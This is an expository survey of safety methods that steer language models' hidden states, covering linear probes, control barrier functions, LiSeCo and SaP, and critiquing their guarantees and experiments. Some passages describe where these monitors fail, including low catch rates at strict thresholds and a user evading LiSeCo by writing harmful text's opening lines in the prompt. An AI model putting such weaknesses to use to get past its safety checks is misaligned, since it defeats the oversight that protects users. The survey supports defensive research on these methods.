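# Safe sets and barrier functions in the hidden states of language models

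## Hidden states, safe sets and barrier functions

A large language model generates text in small pieces, and before it selects each piece it computes long lists of numbers that summarise the text so far. A safe-set method uses examples of harmful and harmless answers to learn which region of the space of possible numbers counts as safe. During generation, it checks whether the current numbers are inside that region and changes them slightly if they are not. The mathematics comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping aircraft, cars and robots on course and out of danger, and several of the methods use a tool from it called the control barrier function. Such methods began to appear in 2024. Their theorems are about whether the numbers are in the learned region, so only tests on the resulting text can show whether it is harmless.

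The approach makes sense only if the model's internal numbers carry information about harm before the harm appears in the text. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this very early in the answer. They had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, write full answers to prompts from five safety benchmarks, used three other models as judges, and kept only the answers on which all three judges agreed. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the model's internal numbers just after the first token (a word or a fragment of one). Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers it catches with the share of answers it flags that are harmful, ranged from about 64 to 83 out of 100 across the ten pairings of model and benchmark. Classifiers that worked from the text, given the first ten tokens of the answer, scored lower in all ten, although Wang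 and colleagues did not retrain most of them for the task. When they trained their own classifier on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell to between 42 and 72. A safe region learned from one kind of harmful request may therefore fit another kind badly.

*AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor for harmful dialogue, goes further and claims that the internal numbers can hold information about the continuation that nobody could fully recover from the visible text. If so, a monitor could raise the alarm before a reader sees anything wrong. But an alarm only lets the operator cut the answer off. Safe-set methods also rely on being able to change the internal numbers and let the computation continue.

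### From tokens to hidden states

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, write text generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a score s(t) for every token t in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(s(t)/T) / Σ exp(s(t′)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature T sets how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. A selection rule then picks either the most probable token (greedy search) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The loop appends the token to the text and starts again.

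*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) describes a single pass through the model as a chain of functions: an embedding map turns the text into vectors, each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and an unembedding map turns the last layer's output into scores. The vector at one layer for one token position is called a hidden state, or activation, and typically consists of several thousand numbers. According to *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the hidden state at one position contains information about the user's query and the whole answer up to that point, so it can serve as a summary of where the answer is heading.

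Each hidden state is followed by one at the next layer and one at the next token, and the papers differ on which of these sequences they treat as time. The intervention has the same form in either case. Software that runs an open model can pause after a chosen layer, add a correction vector to the hidden state, and pass the sum to the next layer, without changing the model's weights.

### Probes

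To correct a hidden state one must first know which hidden states are bad. A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property of the text, such as toxicity, from a hidden state, and a linear probe does so with one weighted sum. For a hidden state h, a list of weights w and an offset c, it computes

p = σ(w·h + c)

where w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fits a probe of exactly this form to hidden states from before the first token of the answer, with labelled harmful and benign prompts as training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, apply the formula at every token while the answer streams out, in a defence that Anthropic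 designed for production traffic. Because one token with a freak score could flag an entire exchange, they average the sums over a sliding window of tokens during training.

A linear probe divides the space of hidden states along the plane where w·h + c = 0, with the states it labels harmful on one side and those it labels safe on the other. A learned safe set is the region of this space that a trained probe or barrier function labels safe, and the safe side of the plane is the simplest example. The set that matters to a user is the intended safe set, which contains the hidden states from which the model would actually produce acceptable text, but nobody observes this set directly.

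The training labels are one source of mismatch between the two. In the usual procedure, which Tran and colleagues follow, a human or an automatic judge labels a complete response, and every token position in the response inherits that label. If an answer opens politely and later turns dangerous, the hidden states from the opening are therefore labeled unsafe. That label may be right if those hidden states already contain signs of the dangerous content. But it may also train the probe to classify polite openings as unsafe.

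A flat safety boundary relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept such as toxicity or sentiment as a direction in hidden-state space, and that a hidden state's position along this direction shows how strongly the concept is present. Cheng and Amo Alonso rely on this hypothesis and call it a critical assumption. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) supports it. Across 12 models from four architectural families, a single stable direction separated harmful from benign prompts, and 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to find it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes have 12.6 million parameters, far more than one weighted sum over one hidden state needs, so the scores are better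 evidence that the information is present in the hidden states than that a flat boundary captures it.

The paper on harmful intent gives several reasons for caution about its result. A probe finds a direction that separates the two classes in the data, but the model's later computation may not depend on that direction. Moving a hidden state along it might improve the probe's score without changing the text much. The experiments also did not include adversarial prompts. Finally, summary scores can make a detector look better than it is. The paper cites a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94, which means that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one 94% of the time. At a threshold that allows false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, this classifier caught 30% of the harmful ones.

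### Fixed-direction steering

The simplest way to act on a direction is fixed-direction steering, which adds the same vector v to the hidden state (or removes it) in every context, without checking whether a change is needed. For example, v can be the average hidden state on harmless text minus the average on harmful text. The method takes little compute because v is computed before generation starts.

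A fixed push moves a hidden state even when no push is needed, and can be too small when one is. Suppose a probe gives each hidden state a safety value, positive on the safe side of the plane and negative on the other, and the push adds 2. A hidden state at +3 moves to +5, which needlessly disturbs a harmless answer. A hidden state at −5 moves to −3 and is still on the unsafe side. Cheng and Amo Alonso criticize ActAdd, an early method of this type, for applying a push of fixed size whether or not the goal has been met. They reserve the word "control" for methods that guarantee where the hidden state ends up, and use "steering" for methods that only nudge it. The distinction is useful, though the guarantee covers the hidden state and not the words the model produces. Tran and colleagues add that a fixed direction can be too coarse and may degrade the model's usefulness.

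A better rule would leave safe hidden states alone and move unsafe ones only as far as necessary. Control engineers have had such a rule for some years.

### Safe sets and forward invariance

In control theory the state x of a system is the list of quantities that determines what it can do next, such as the position and speed of a car. The control input u is whatever the controller can choose, for instance the force on the brakes. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the field, consider systems of the form

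dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f describes how the state drifts when the input is zero, and g describes how the input affects the state. The designer also picks a barrier function b. States with b(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and states with b(x) < 0 are unsafe. For a car following another, the survey sets b to the distance between them minus the follower's speed times a minimum time gap, so b is negative when the follower is too close for its speed.

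The goal is to establish forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. In the 1940s, Nagumo found the condition for a system without inputs. At every point on the boundary, where b = 0, the rate of change of b must be zero or positive, so the state can move along the boundary or back inside but cannot cross it. This condition is exact, but it doesn't constrain a controller until the state reaches the boundary. Some later authors required that b never decrease anywhere in the set. This is safe but far too strict, because a car under this rule could never get closer to the one in front.

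The modern condition lies between these extremes. The rate of change of the barrier must be at least minus α times its value:

db/dt ≥ −α b(x)

with α a positive number. (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero.) Far inside the set b is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at b = 0 it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. A system that uses up its full allowance has b shrinking like exp(−αt), a curve that approaches zero without crossing it. A function b is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some available control input satisfies the inequality. Ames and colleagues also report a converse. For closed and bounded safe sets, under a mild condition on the boundary, any set that a controller can keep invariant has a barrier function of this kind, so the condition excludes nothing that was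 achievable.

### The same condition in steps

A language model advances token by token or layer by layer, so the version for discrete steps is often the more natural one. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the idea over for a walking robot. The common form today requires the next value of the barrier to be at least a fixed fraction of the present one:

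b(next) ≥ (1 − γ) b(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines b as a discrete-time CBF if, at every state in the safe set, some available input meets this inequality. The guarantee fails if even one safe state has no such input.

Suppose the barrier's value is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. The next value must be at least 0.4. If the barrier falls as far as allowed at every step, the bounds after that are 0.2, 0.1 and so on. If it falls only to 0.6 at the first step, the next bound is 0.3. Each bound is half of a positive number, so the barrier stays positive and the state never leaves the set. After k steps the barrier is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023), a paper on robust control, proves invariance by applying the inequality k times in this way.

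The same paper considers a state that starts outside the safe set. If b starts at −0.8 and γ is again 0.5, the next values must be at least −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. The state approaches the safe set, but the inequality doesn't require it to enter within any particular number of steps. This matters for text generation because a harmful answer may need only a few tokens. With γ = 1, the condition becomes b(next) ≥ 0, so the very next state must be safe.

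The choice of γ also affects whether a solution exists. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, found that a small γ keeps the system further from the edge but may leave no input that satisfies the constraint, while a large one makes a solution more likely and may hardly constrain the system at all. (The symbol is not uniform across the literature. Miyaoka and Inoue write γ for the fraction that must remain, which is 1 − γ here.)

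### The safety filter

A barrier condition rules inputs in or out, and usually leaves many to choose from. A safety filter resolves the choice by staying close to what the system was going to do anyway. It takes the input u₀ that the ordinary controller proposes and solves

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to db/dt ≥ −α b(x)

The norm ‖u − u₀‖ is the size of the change. Minimising its square under constraints that are linear in u is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The constraint here is linear because the input enters the equation of motion only through the term g(x)u.

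Suppose a cart is 2 metres from a wall. The control input is its speed, the barrier is its distance to the wall, and α is 1 per second. The condition then limits the approach speed, in metres per second, to the distance in metres. If the driver asks for 1 metre per second, the filter changes nothing, but it reduces a request for 3 to 2. Half a metre from the wall, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

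With a single constraint and no limits on the input, one can write the answer down without running a solver. Let the rate of change of b be p + a·u, where p collects the drift and a is the vector that describes how the input affects the barrier. If u₀ meets the condition, the filter returns it. Otherwise let r be the shortfall, −αb − p − a·u₀, and the answer is

u = u₀ + (r/‖a‖²) a

The correction points in the direction that increases the barrier function fastest and is just long enough to make up the shortfall. In fixed-direction steering, neither the length of the correction nor whether it is applied depends on the current state.

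The problem can be harder in discrete time, because the constraint involves the value of b at the next state, which may depend on u in a complicated way. Agrawal and Sreenath therefore obtained a general nonlinear program instead of a quadratic one. The correction still has a simple formula if b is a linear probe and the input is a vector added to the hidden state, because b then changes by a weighted sum of the input's entries. Curved boundaries fit the data more closely but require approximation or more computation. Another limitation of these filters, whether the boundary is flat or curved, is that they use the current state and make no prediction beyond it. Zeng and colleagues call them greedy for this reason.

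### What the classical guarantee assumes

Ames and colleagues' central theorem is that the safe set is forward invariant if b is a CBF, its gradient does not vanish on the set's boundary, and the controller always picks an input that satisfies the CBF condition and varies smoothly enough with the state. These conditions rest on assumptions that a car or a robot meets approximately, but that need a separate argument for a language model.

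The designer must know the dynamics, since the filter uses f and g to calculate what an input will do. The method can tolerate small errors. The theorem implies that a state pushed out of the set by noise moves back towards it. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) extended the theory to systems whose equations of motion differ somewhat from the model. But in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues note that the guarantees traditionally apply to continuous-time, deterministic systems with bounded uncertainty. Text generation proceeds in discrete steps and normally includes a random draw at every token.

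The barrier must also be correct. An engineer can write down and measure the distance to a wall, but nobody can write down the set of hidden states that lead to acceptable text. Every method in this field therefore learns its barrier from labelled examples, and the theorem applies to the learned safe set. Tran and colleagues state that their system's guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. This is probably the hardest assumption to check, because checking it would require knowing the intended safe set.

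Finally, the controller needs sufficient authority, meaning inputs strong enough to meet the condition in any state the system may reach. A car heading for a wall one metre away at motorway speed has not yet crashed, but it can't brake in time. Where inputs are limited, Ames and colleagues advise shrinking the safe set to states from which some evasive manoeuvre still works. One way is to simulate the manoeuvre from each state and set the barrier to the worst safety value along the path. A method that can add any vector to a hidden state has full authority over that state, but its authority over the text is less direct because the remaining layers and the choice of token come in between.

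### Control theory reaches language models

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot as a discrete-time stochastic dynamical system and examines which states a user could bring about through prompts. It suggests that the designer add their own input to keep the system away from toxic states with as little interference as possible. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) also treats the prompt as the control input, and reports that prompts of at most ten tokens could make a model output the correct next token of a text at least 97% of the time.

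The later work applies the input to the hidden state or the token probabilities instead of the prompt, and tests the results on a few standard benchmarks. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with an automatic judge. Researchers use it to measure the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and tests whether a corrected model has kept its knowledge. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems that take several steps to solve.

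## LiSeCo: keeping a linear probe's score within a range

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, is close to the simplest possible safe-set method. It trains a linear probe at each layer, lets the user choose an acceptable range of probe scores, and makes the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the score into that range. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso introduced it in May 2024, in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, to keep a model from writing toxic text. Cheng and Amo Alonso have since revised and retitled the paper, adding two tasks, avoiding negative sentiment and switching from English to Spanish. The revised method also lets the user set a lower limit on the score as well as an upper one.

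The claim has also become more modest. According to the 2024 abstract, the intervention is "guaranteed (in probability) to steer the output into the allowed region". Most readers would take "the output" to mean the text, which the theorem does not cover. In the revised version, Cheng and colleagues claim control only over the hidden states and rely on experiments to show the effect on the text. "In probability" refers to the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. The theorem guarantees that this estimate will not exceed the chosen limit, and that guarantee does not depend on chance.

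### The probe and the allowed range

At layer t the probe computes a score from the hidden state hₜ:

pₜ = σ(wₜ·hₜ)

This is the linear probe described earlier, without the offset. The user picks two limits, p_min and p_max, and the learned safe set at layer t contains every hidden state whose score lies between them. To avoid toxic text, the user sets p_min to 0 and p_max to a small value, which was 0.005 in Cheng and colleagues' main comparisons. With other limits, the same method can be used to get more of an attribute, or an intermediate amount.

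Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, a limit on the score is also a limit on the weighted sum inside it. A score of at most p_max means

wₜ·hₜ ≤ k, where k = log(p_max / (1 − p_max))

For p_max = 0.5, k is 0, and for p_max = 0.005, it is about −5.29. (The 2024 version uses log(1/p − 1) instead, which has the opposite sign, because its weights point towards harmless text.) The hidden states that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. If p_min is 0, this half-space is the whole safe set. If both limits apply, the safe set is the slab between two parallel planes.

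To train the probes, Cheng and colleagues ran labelled texts through each model and recorded the hidden state at the last token, the only position with access to the entire text. For toxicity they used 30,000 online comments, half of which human annotators had marked as toxic. The sentiment data were tweets and reviews of films, businesses and products, and the language data came from FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. They trained on four fifths of each dataset and validated on the rest. Training a probe for one layer took about two minutes on a single graphics processor. The toxicity probes' accuracy did not fall badly when they cut the training set from about 24,000 comments to 250.

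In the middle layers, the probes correctly classified about 90% of the validation texts for toxicity, over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. Accuracy was lower in the early layers and levelled off around layer 8, so the method doesn't intervene in earlier layers. Even on texts that resemble its training data, a probe with 90% accuracy puts one in ten on the wrong side of its plane, so LiSeCo can correct a text that doesn't need it or miss one that does.

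### Why the method treats each layer alone

Ideally one would choose the corrections at all layers together. Let θₜ be the correction at layer t, and T the number of layers. Cheng and colleagues write the full problem as

minimise ‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

subject to, at every layer t,

p_min ≤ σ(wₜ·(hₜ + θₜ)) ≤ p_max

hₜ₊₁ = layerₜ(hₜ + θₜ)

with the embedded prompt as the starting point. The sum measures how far the corrections take the model from its normal course, and serves as a stand-in for damage to the text. The first constraint keeps each corrected hidden state in its layer's safe set. The second expresses the fact that each layer works on the corrected output of the layer below. In this formulation the layers play the part of time steps.

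The second constraint makes the problem hard. A correction at layer 10 changes the hidden state at every later layer, and therefore how much correction those layers need. The standard tool for such problems, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step, finding the best way to finish from each possible state. It gives a formula when the steps are simple enough, for example linear. But a transformer layer is a complicated nonlinear function, so the problem is highly non-convex, and a numerical search can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. The search would also have to send gradients back through the layers during text generation, which would slow the model down considerably.

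Cheng and colleagues therefore drop the connection between layers and solve a separate problem at each one:

minimise ‖θₜ‖² subject to p_min ≤ σ(wₜ·(hₜ + θₜ)) ≤ p_max

The model computes a layer as usual, LiSeCo corrects the result if necessary, and the next layer continues from there. Every corrected layer still meets its constraint exactly, so the relaxation keeps the guarantee, but the total change may not be the smallest possible. Suppose a correction of length 1 is enough at layer 8 but leads to a state at layer 9 that needs a correction of length 3. The sum of the squared lengths is 1 + 9 = 10. A correction of length 2 at layer 8 might have made the one at layer 9 unnecessary, for a total of 4. LiSeCo would still make the corrections of length 1 and 3, because it chooses the correction at layer 8 without considering its effect on layer 9.

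Cheng and colleagues consider this acceptable because the cost function is only meant to keep the model close to its normal behaviour, and nobody could be sure of finding the true optimum anyway. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) instead approximates the layers as linear, so that the standard tools apply again.

### The correction as a projection

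The problem for a single layer has an exact solution that needs only school geometry. Suppose the weighted sum w·h is above the limit k, so that the correction θ has to lower it by w·h − k. Any θ is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles has no effect on the weighted sum and only makes θ longer, so the shortest correction does without it. That leaves θ = s w for some number s. The corrected sum is then w·h + s‖w‖², and setting it equal to k gives

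θ = ((k − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

The length of this vector is (w·h − k)/‖w‖, the distance from the hidden state to the plane. The method thus moves the hidden state to the nearest point of the safe set, which is called projection. If the score is below p_min, the same formula applies with k computed from p_min, and the correction points in the opposite direction. If the score is already in the range, the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint is zero, so the method leaves the hidden state unchanged.

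The formula is the same as the safety filter's in the previous section, with a proposed input of zero, the barrier function b(h) = k − w·h, and γ = 1, which gives the strictest barrier condition.

Take a hidden state with only two numbers, h = (1, 1), and probe weights w = (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 + 4 = 7, which the sigmoid turns into a toxicity score of about 0.999. With a limit of 0.5, k is 0. Since ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the correction is

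θ = (−7/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.84, −1.12)

and its length is 7/5 = 1.4. The corrected state is (0.16, −0.12). Its weighted sum is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the score is exactly 0.5.

With the stricter limit of 0.005, the weighted sum has to fall from 7 to −5.29. The correction points in the same direction, but its length is 12.29/5, or about 2.46. Each further tenfold reduction of the limit lowers k by about 2.3 and lengthens the correction in this example by 0.46. Even a limit of one in a hundred million requires a correction of only about 5.1, so very small limits are practical, at least judging by the correction's length.

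The method also intervenes more often when the limit is stricter. The hidden state (1, −1) has a weighted sum of −1 and a score of 0.27. The method leaves it unchanged if the limit is 0.5, but moves it by 0.86 if the limit is 0.005. At the stricter limit, the method leaves a hidden state unchanged only if the probe gives it at least a 99.5% chance of being harmless.

In an appendix to the revised paper, Cheng and colleagues swap the goal and the constraint, minimizing the toxicity score under a limit on the correction's length. The solution is to push the hidden state by exactly the permitted length along the probe's direction, wherever the state is. This is fixed-direction steering with a vector taken from a probe. Fixed-direction steering and LiSeCo therefore solve two versions of the same problem, with the designer setting the length of the push in the first and where the hidden state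 must end up in the second.

The exact formula also makes the method fast. In the 2024 experiments, the average time per token rose by about 17% on Llama-3-8B (from 0.113 to 0.132 seconds) and about 8% on Mistral-7B (from 0.157 to 0.169 seconds).

### Probe scores after correction

The main experiments in the revised paper run the open models Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B on all three tasks. To build the test sets, Cheng and colleagues let each model continue a set of prompts without correction, then selected prompts so that half of these continuations had the unwanted attribute (toxic, negative or English) and half did not. They used the first half to test whether the method removes the attribute, and the second to test whether it damages text that was already fine.

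In tests with narrow target ranges, from 0.01 ± 0.01 to 0.99 ± 0.01, LiSeCo kept the trained probes' scores for the corrected hidden states inside the requested range for every model and task.

This result was guaranteed, because the formula for the correction comes from solving the equation that puts the probe's score on the edge of the range. Scoring the corrected state with the same probe is a useful test of the software, since it would have revealed a wrong sign or a correction at the wrong position, but a probe with random weights would have passed as well. The experiment therefore confirms that the hidden states are in the learned safe set but doesn't show whether that set resembles the intended one. Cheng and colleagues prove that controlling the probe's score would also control the text if the probe matched the rest of the model's computation at every possible hidden state, but they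 concede that this rarely holds.

### Fluency compared with other methods

A method could remove all toxicity by making the model produce gibberish, so Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each token from the ones before. They compared LiSeCo with ActAdd, AcT and prompting. For ActAdd, the fixed vector was the difference between the hidden states for two words such as "toxicity" and "kindness". AcT rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state so that hidden states from unwanted text come to resemble those from wanted text. For prompting, they instructed the chat-tuned version of each model to avoid harmful or negative content, or to write in Spanish.

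LiSeCo kept perplexity close to that of the uncorrected model. On the Spanish task, it succeeded almost every time and had the lowest perplexity of the methods tested. On sentiment, it performed about as well as AcT and better than the rest. Its advantage was clearest on prompts whose continuations were harmless without intervention, where it left both the safety scores and the perplexity almost unchanged. ActAdd and prompting made these continuations less natural, as did AcT to a smaller degree. This fits LiSeCo's design, because the other methods, unlike LiSeCo, intervene even when nothing needs correcting.

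Parts of the comparison favour LiSeCo or make the results hard to interpret. The ActAdd baseline was weak. The best setting Cheng and colleagues found for it had a strength of 1, although they report that the model began to repeat tokens at every strength of 1 or more. The test sets also contain prompts chosen because the uncorrected model had responded badly to them. Almost any disturbance would change the model's responses to such prompts, and the new responses would be less toxic on average. Testing corrections of the same length in random directions would show how much of the improvement comes from the probe.

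Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of quality. In the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues themselves rated the naturalness of continuations from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings did not correlate with perplexity, because text that keeps repeating one fragment is unnatural but easy to predict. By these ratings, LiSeCo's text remained natural and ActAdd's did not, which supports the later result. However, the ratings for toxic prompts covered only 25 to 37 continuations per model.

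### Which layers to correct

Cheng and colleagues also varied which layers they corrected on the Spanish task. A language classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was in Spanish. Each cell in the table shows the average of that probability, followed by the perplexity.

| Layers corrected | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer only | 0.78 / 9.0 | 0.46 / 11.1 | 0.57 / 8.6 |
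| Layers before layer 8 | 0.80 / 14.1 | 0.46 / 10.7 | 0.76 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 and above | 0.99 / 11.0 | 0.92 / 10.6 | 0.99 / 11.8 |
| All layers | 0.99 / 21.5 | 0.96 / 10.4 | 0.98 / 41.8 |

If these runs used the balanced test set, about half the continuations would have been in Spanish without any correction, so a value near 0.5 means the method achieved little. Correcting Gemma's middle layer, for example, seems to have had no effect on the language of the text. The theorem holds in every row of the table, since each corrected hidden state has the required score at its own layer, but the rows differ in how much of the change remains after the later layers. Corrections from layer 8 upwards gave the best balance for Llama and Mistral. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the early layers too, perplexity nearly doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Mistral. They suggest that the early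 layers are still processing the meaning of the input.

The text can also lag behind the hidden states. After an English prompt, Llama and Mistral usually switched to Spanish at once, but Gemma often wrote several more English words first. Cheng and colleagues conclude that LiSeCo is better at keeping a model out of an undesirable region than at moving it out of one. This is a weakness for safety, because a user who wants harmful text can write its first lines in the prompt.

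### A larger test on multilingual models

Multilingual models tend to drift into English or another well-resourced language, especially in long answers. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, adapted LiSeCo to this problem and tested it much more widely, on eight models and all twelve ordered pairs of English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Language is a good test of the method because software can detect fairly reliably whether the intervention worked. However, the paper is not about safety, and it is not an independent replication because Amo Alonso is one of LiSeCo's inventors.

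The paper also gives a reason to prefer the shortest correction. According to the semantic hub hypothesis, a model represents a sentence and its translation by similar hidden states, so the original is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the target language. Michaelov and colleagues infer that moving to the nearest point in the target language's region should preserve the meaning. This is plausible, but the hypothesis is about the hidden states of real sentences, and the nearest point in that region need not correspond to any sentence.

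For each test item, the model read the beginning of a short story in one language and had to write the last sentence in another, with no instruction to switch. An answer succeeded only if it passed three checks. A language classifier had to recognise the target language. The sentence had to be closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, as measured by a separate model that places sentences from different languages in a common space. Its perplexity could be at most two standard deviations above the average for text that the model wrote in that language without correction. Michaelov and colleagues computed perplexity with simple word-sequence statistics rather than a neural model, because neural models are themselves prone to repetition and may score repetitive text too favourably. This at least partly addresses the problem that Cheng and colleagues ran into in 2024.

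Michaelov and colleagues mainly compared LiSeCo with the difference-in-means method, which uses a fixed vector from the average hidden state in one language to the average in the other. LiSeCo did better on five of the eight models: BLOOM, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Tiny Aya. There was no clear difference on Qwen 3, and LiSeCo did worse on EuroLLM and Gemma 3. LiSeCo was also easier to set up. With a single setting for all models, it still did better on the same five, even though the researchers had chosen the best layer for the fixed vector separately for each model.

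That setting was a limit of 10⁻⁸ at every layer above the embedding. If the probe's scores were realistic probabilities, a limit of about 1% should have been enough. The need for such a small value suggests that the limit controls the strength of the push, and that we shouldn't read it as the chance of getting the wrong language.

All eight models could be steered into English, but EuroLLM and Gemma 3 were hard to steer from English into other languages. EuroLLM could be steered from English only into Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the probes are the cause. As with harmful intent, a direction may separate two classes almost perfectly even if the model doesn't use it to generate text.

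They also point out a limitation of using one plane to separate two classes. A plane between English and Hindi divides the whole space of hidden states, including those for every other language the model handles. The "Hindi" side may therefore contain states for Tamil or French, so a correction that crosses the plane may not reach Hindi. Cheng and colleagues seem to have had a similar problem, as their Gemma model often produced French or Portuguese instead of Spanish when the prompts differed from the training data. Toxicity may raise the same difficulty, since "not toxic" covers all other text, fluent or not. Harmful text also comes in many kinds, which a single plane may be unable to separate from the rest.

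## SaP: a safe region bounded by many learned planes

SaP, short for Safety Polytope, uses many planes where LiSeCo uses one, so different planes can exclude different kinds of harm, for example violent text or privacy violations. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn the planes from labelled examples without changing the model's weights. The planes enclose a polytope, and each forms one facet. A hidden state counts as safe only if it lies on the safe side of every facet.

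The shape is a substantive assumption that safe text lies in one convex region, with harmful text around it. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Chen and colleagues support this assumption with an argument from the theory of sequential decisions.

### The argument from constrained decision processes

A Markov decision process describes an agent that repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model.

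A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. For every cost c, the policy π has to satisfy

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

The sum runs over all time steps t, and E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The limit therefore applies to an average over many runs, and a single run may exceed it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. It is unrelated to the γ in the barrier condition.

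*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how to infer such limits from examples of safe behaviour when the costs are unknown. Two of SaP's three authors, Chen and Krause, also worked on it. The 2023 paper assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, c(s, a) = φ·f(s, a). For a car, the features might include its speed and whether it has left the road. A policy's total cost is then φ·f(π), where f(π) is the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. In the space of these averages, each limit φ·f(π) ≤ ξ has a plane as its boundary, and the safe policies fill a polytope.

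This set is convex because any mixture of safe policies is also safe. Suppose the limit is 0.7 and two policies have expected costs of 0.2 and 0.6. Choosing between them with a fair coin before each run gives an expected cost of 0.4, and any other mixture also lands between 0.2 and 0.6. Lindner and colleagues use this fact to build a safe set from demonstrations alone. They take the average features of each safe demonstrator and form the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They prove that every policy whose average features lie in the hull is safe. In a simulated road intersection, every policy they found inside the hull respected the true limits, and with about 200 demonstrations the car also drove well. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

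SaP applies its planes to single hidden states instead of a policy's averages. This step is partly sound. If φ·f ≤ (1 − γ)ξ holds at every step of every run, the discounted total cannot exceed ξ, so keeping each state inside suitable planes is enough to keep the average inside too. Constraining each state is also stricter, which is welcome in a safety method. A model that writes one harmful answer in a thousand might stay within a limit on the average, but that one answer would still violate a rule for single states.

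The convexity of the set of safe policies does not carry over to hidden states. Choosing between two safe policies by coin toss yields one safe answer or the other, but the point halfway between two safe hidden states is a third vector that belongs to neither answer. Lindner and colleagues' theorem does not cover the text a model would produce from that vector. The set of safe policies could be convex even if the hidden states behind safe answers lay in scattered clusters with unsafe ones in between.

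Their guarantee also depends on building the set from the inside, using demonstrations already known to be safe. SaP instead fits its planes to safe and unsafe examples, so like any classifier, it can put an unsafe example on the wrong side. SaP doesn't need safe demonstrations alone or ready-made features, which Lindner and colleagues give as their method's main limitation, but their proof relies on both. The theory is therefore a reason to try a polytope, but only experiments can show whether one fits the hidden states of a language model.

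### The concept encoder

SaP does not place its planes directly in the space of hidden states. A trained map called the concept encoder first turns the hidden state h into a list of features z = g(h), and the safe region consists of the hidden states that satisfy

φₖ·g(h) ≤ ξₖ for every facet k

The training loss penalizes the sum of the features' absolute values. This pushes most features to zero, so that a few active ones describe each example. The penalty is meant to make each feature correspond to something a person could name, so that a facet's weights show which of these it responds to.

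Because of the encoder, the region is certain to be a polytope only in feature space. In a later variant of the method, the encoder ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A plane in feature space then corresponds to a surface with kinks in the space of hidden states, and the region it bounds there need not be convex. The argument from decision processes assumed features fixed in advance. If the features are learned, training can produce ones in which a convex region happens to fit, which makes the convexity assumption easier to satisfy but less informative about the model.

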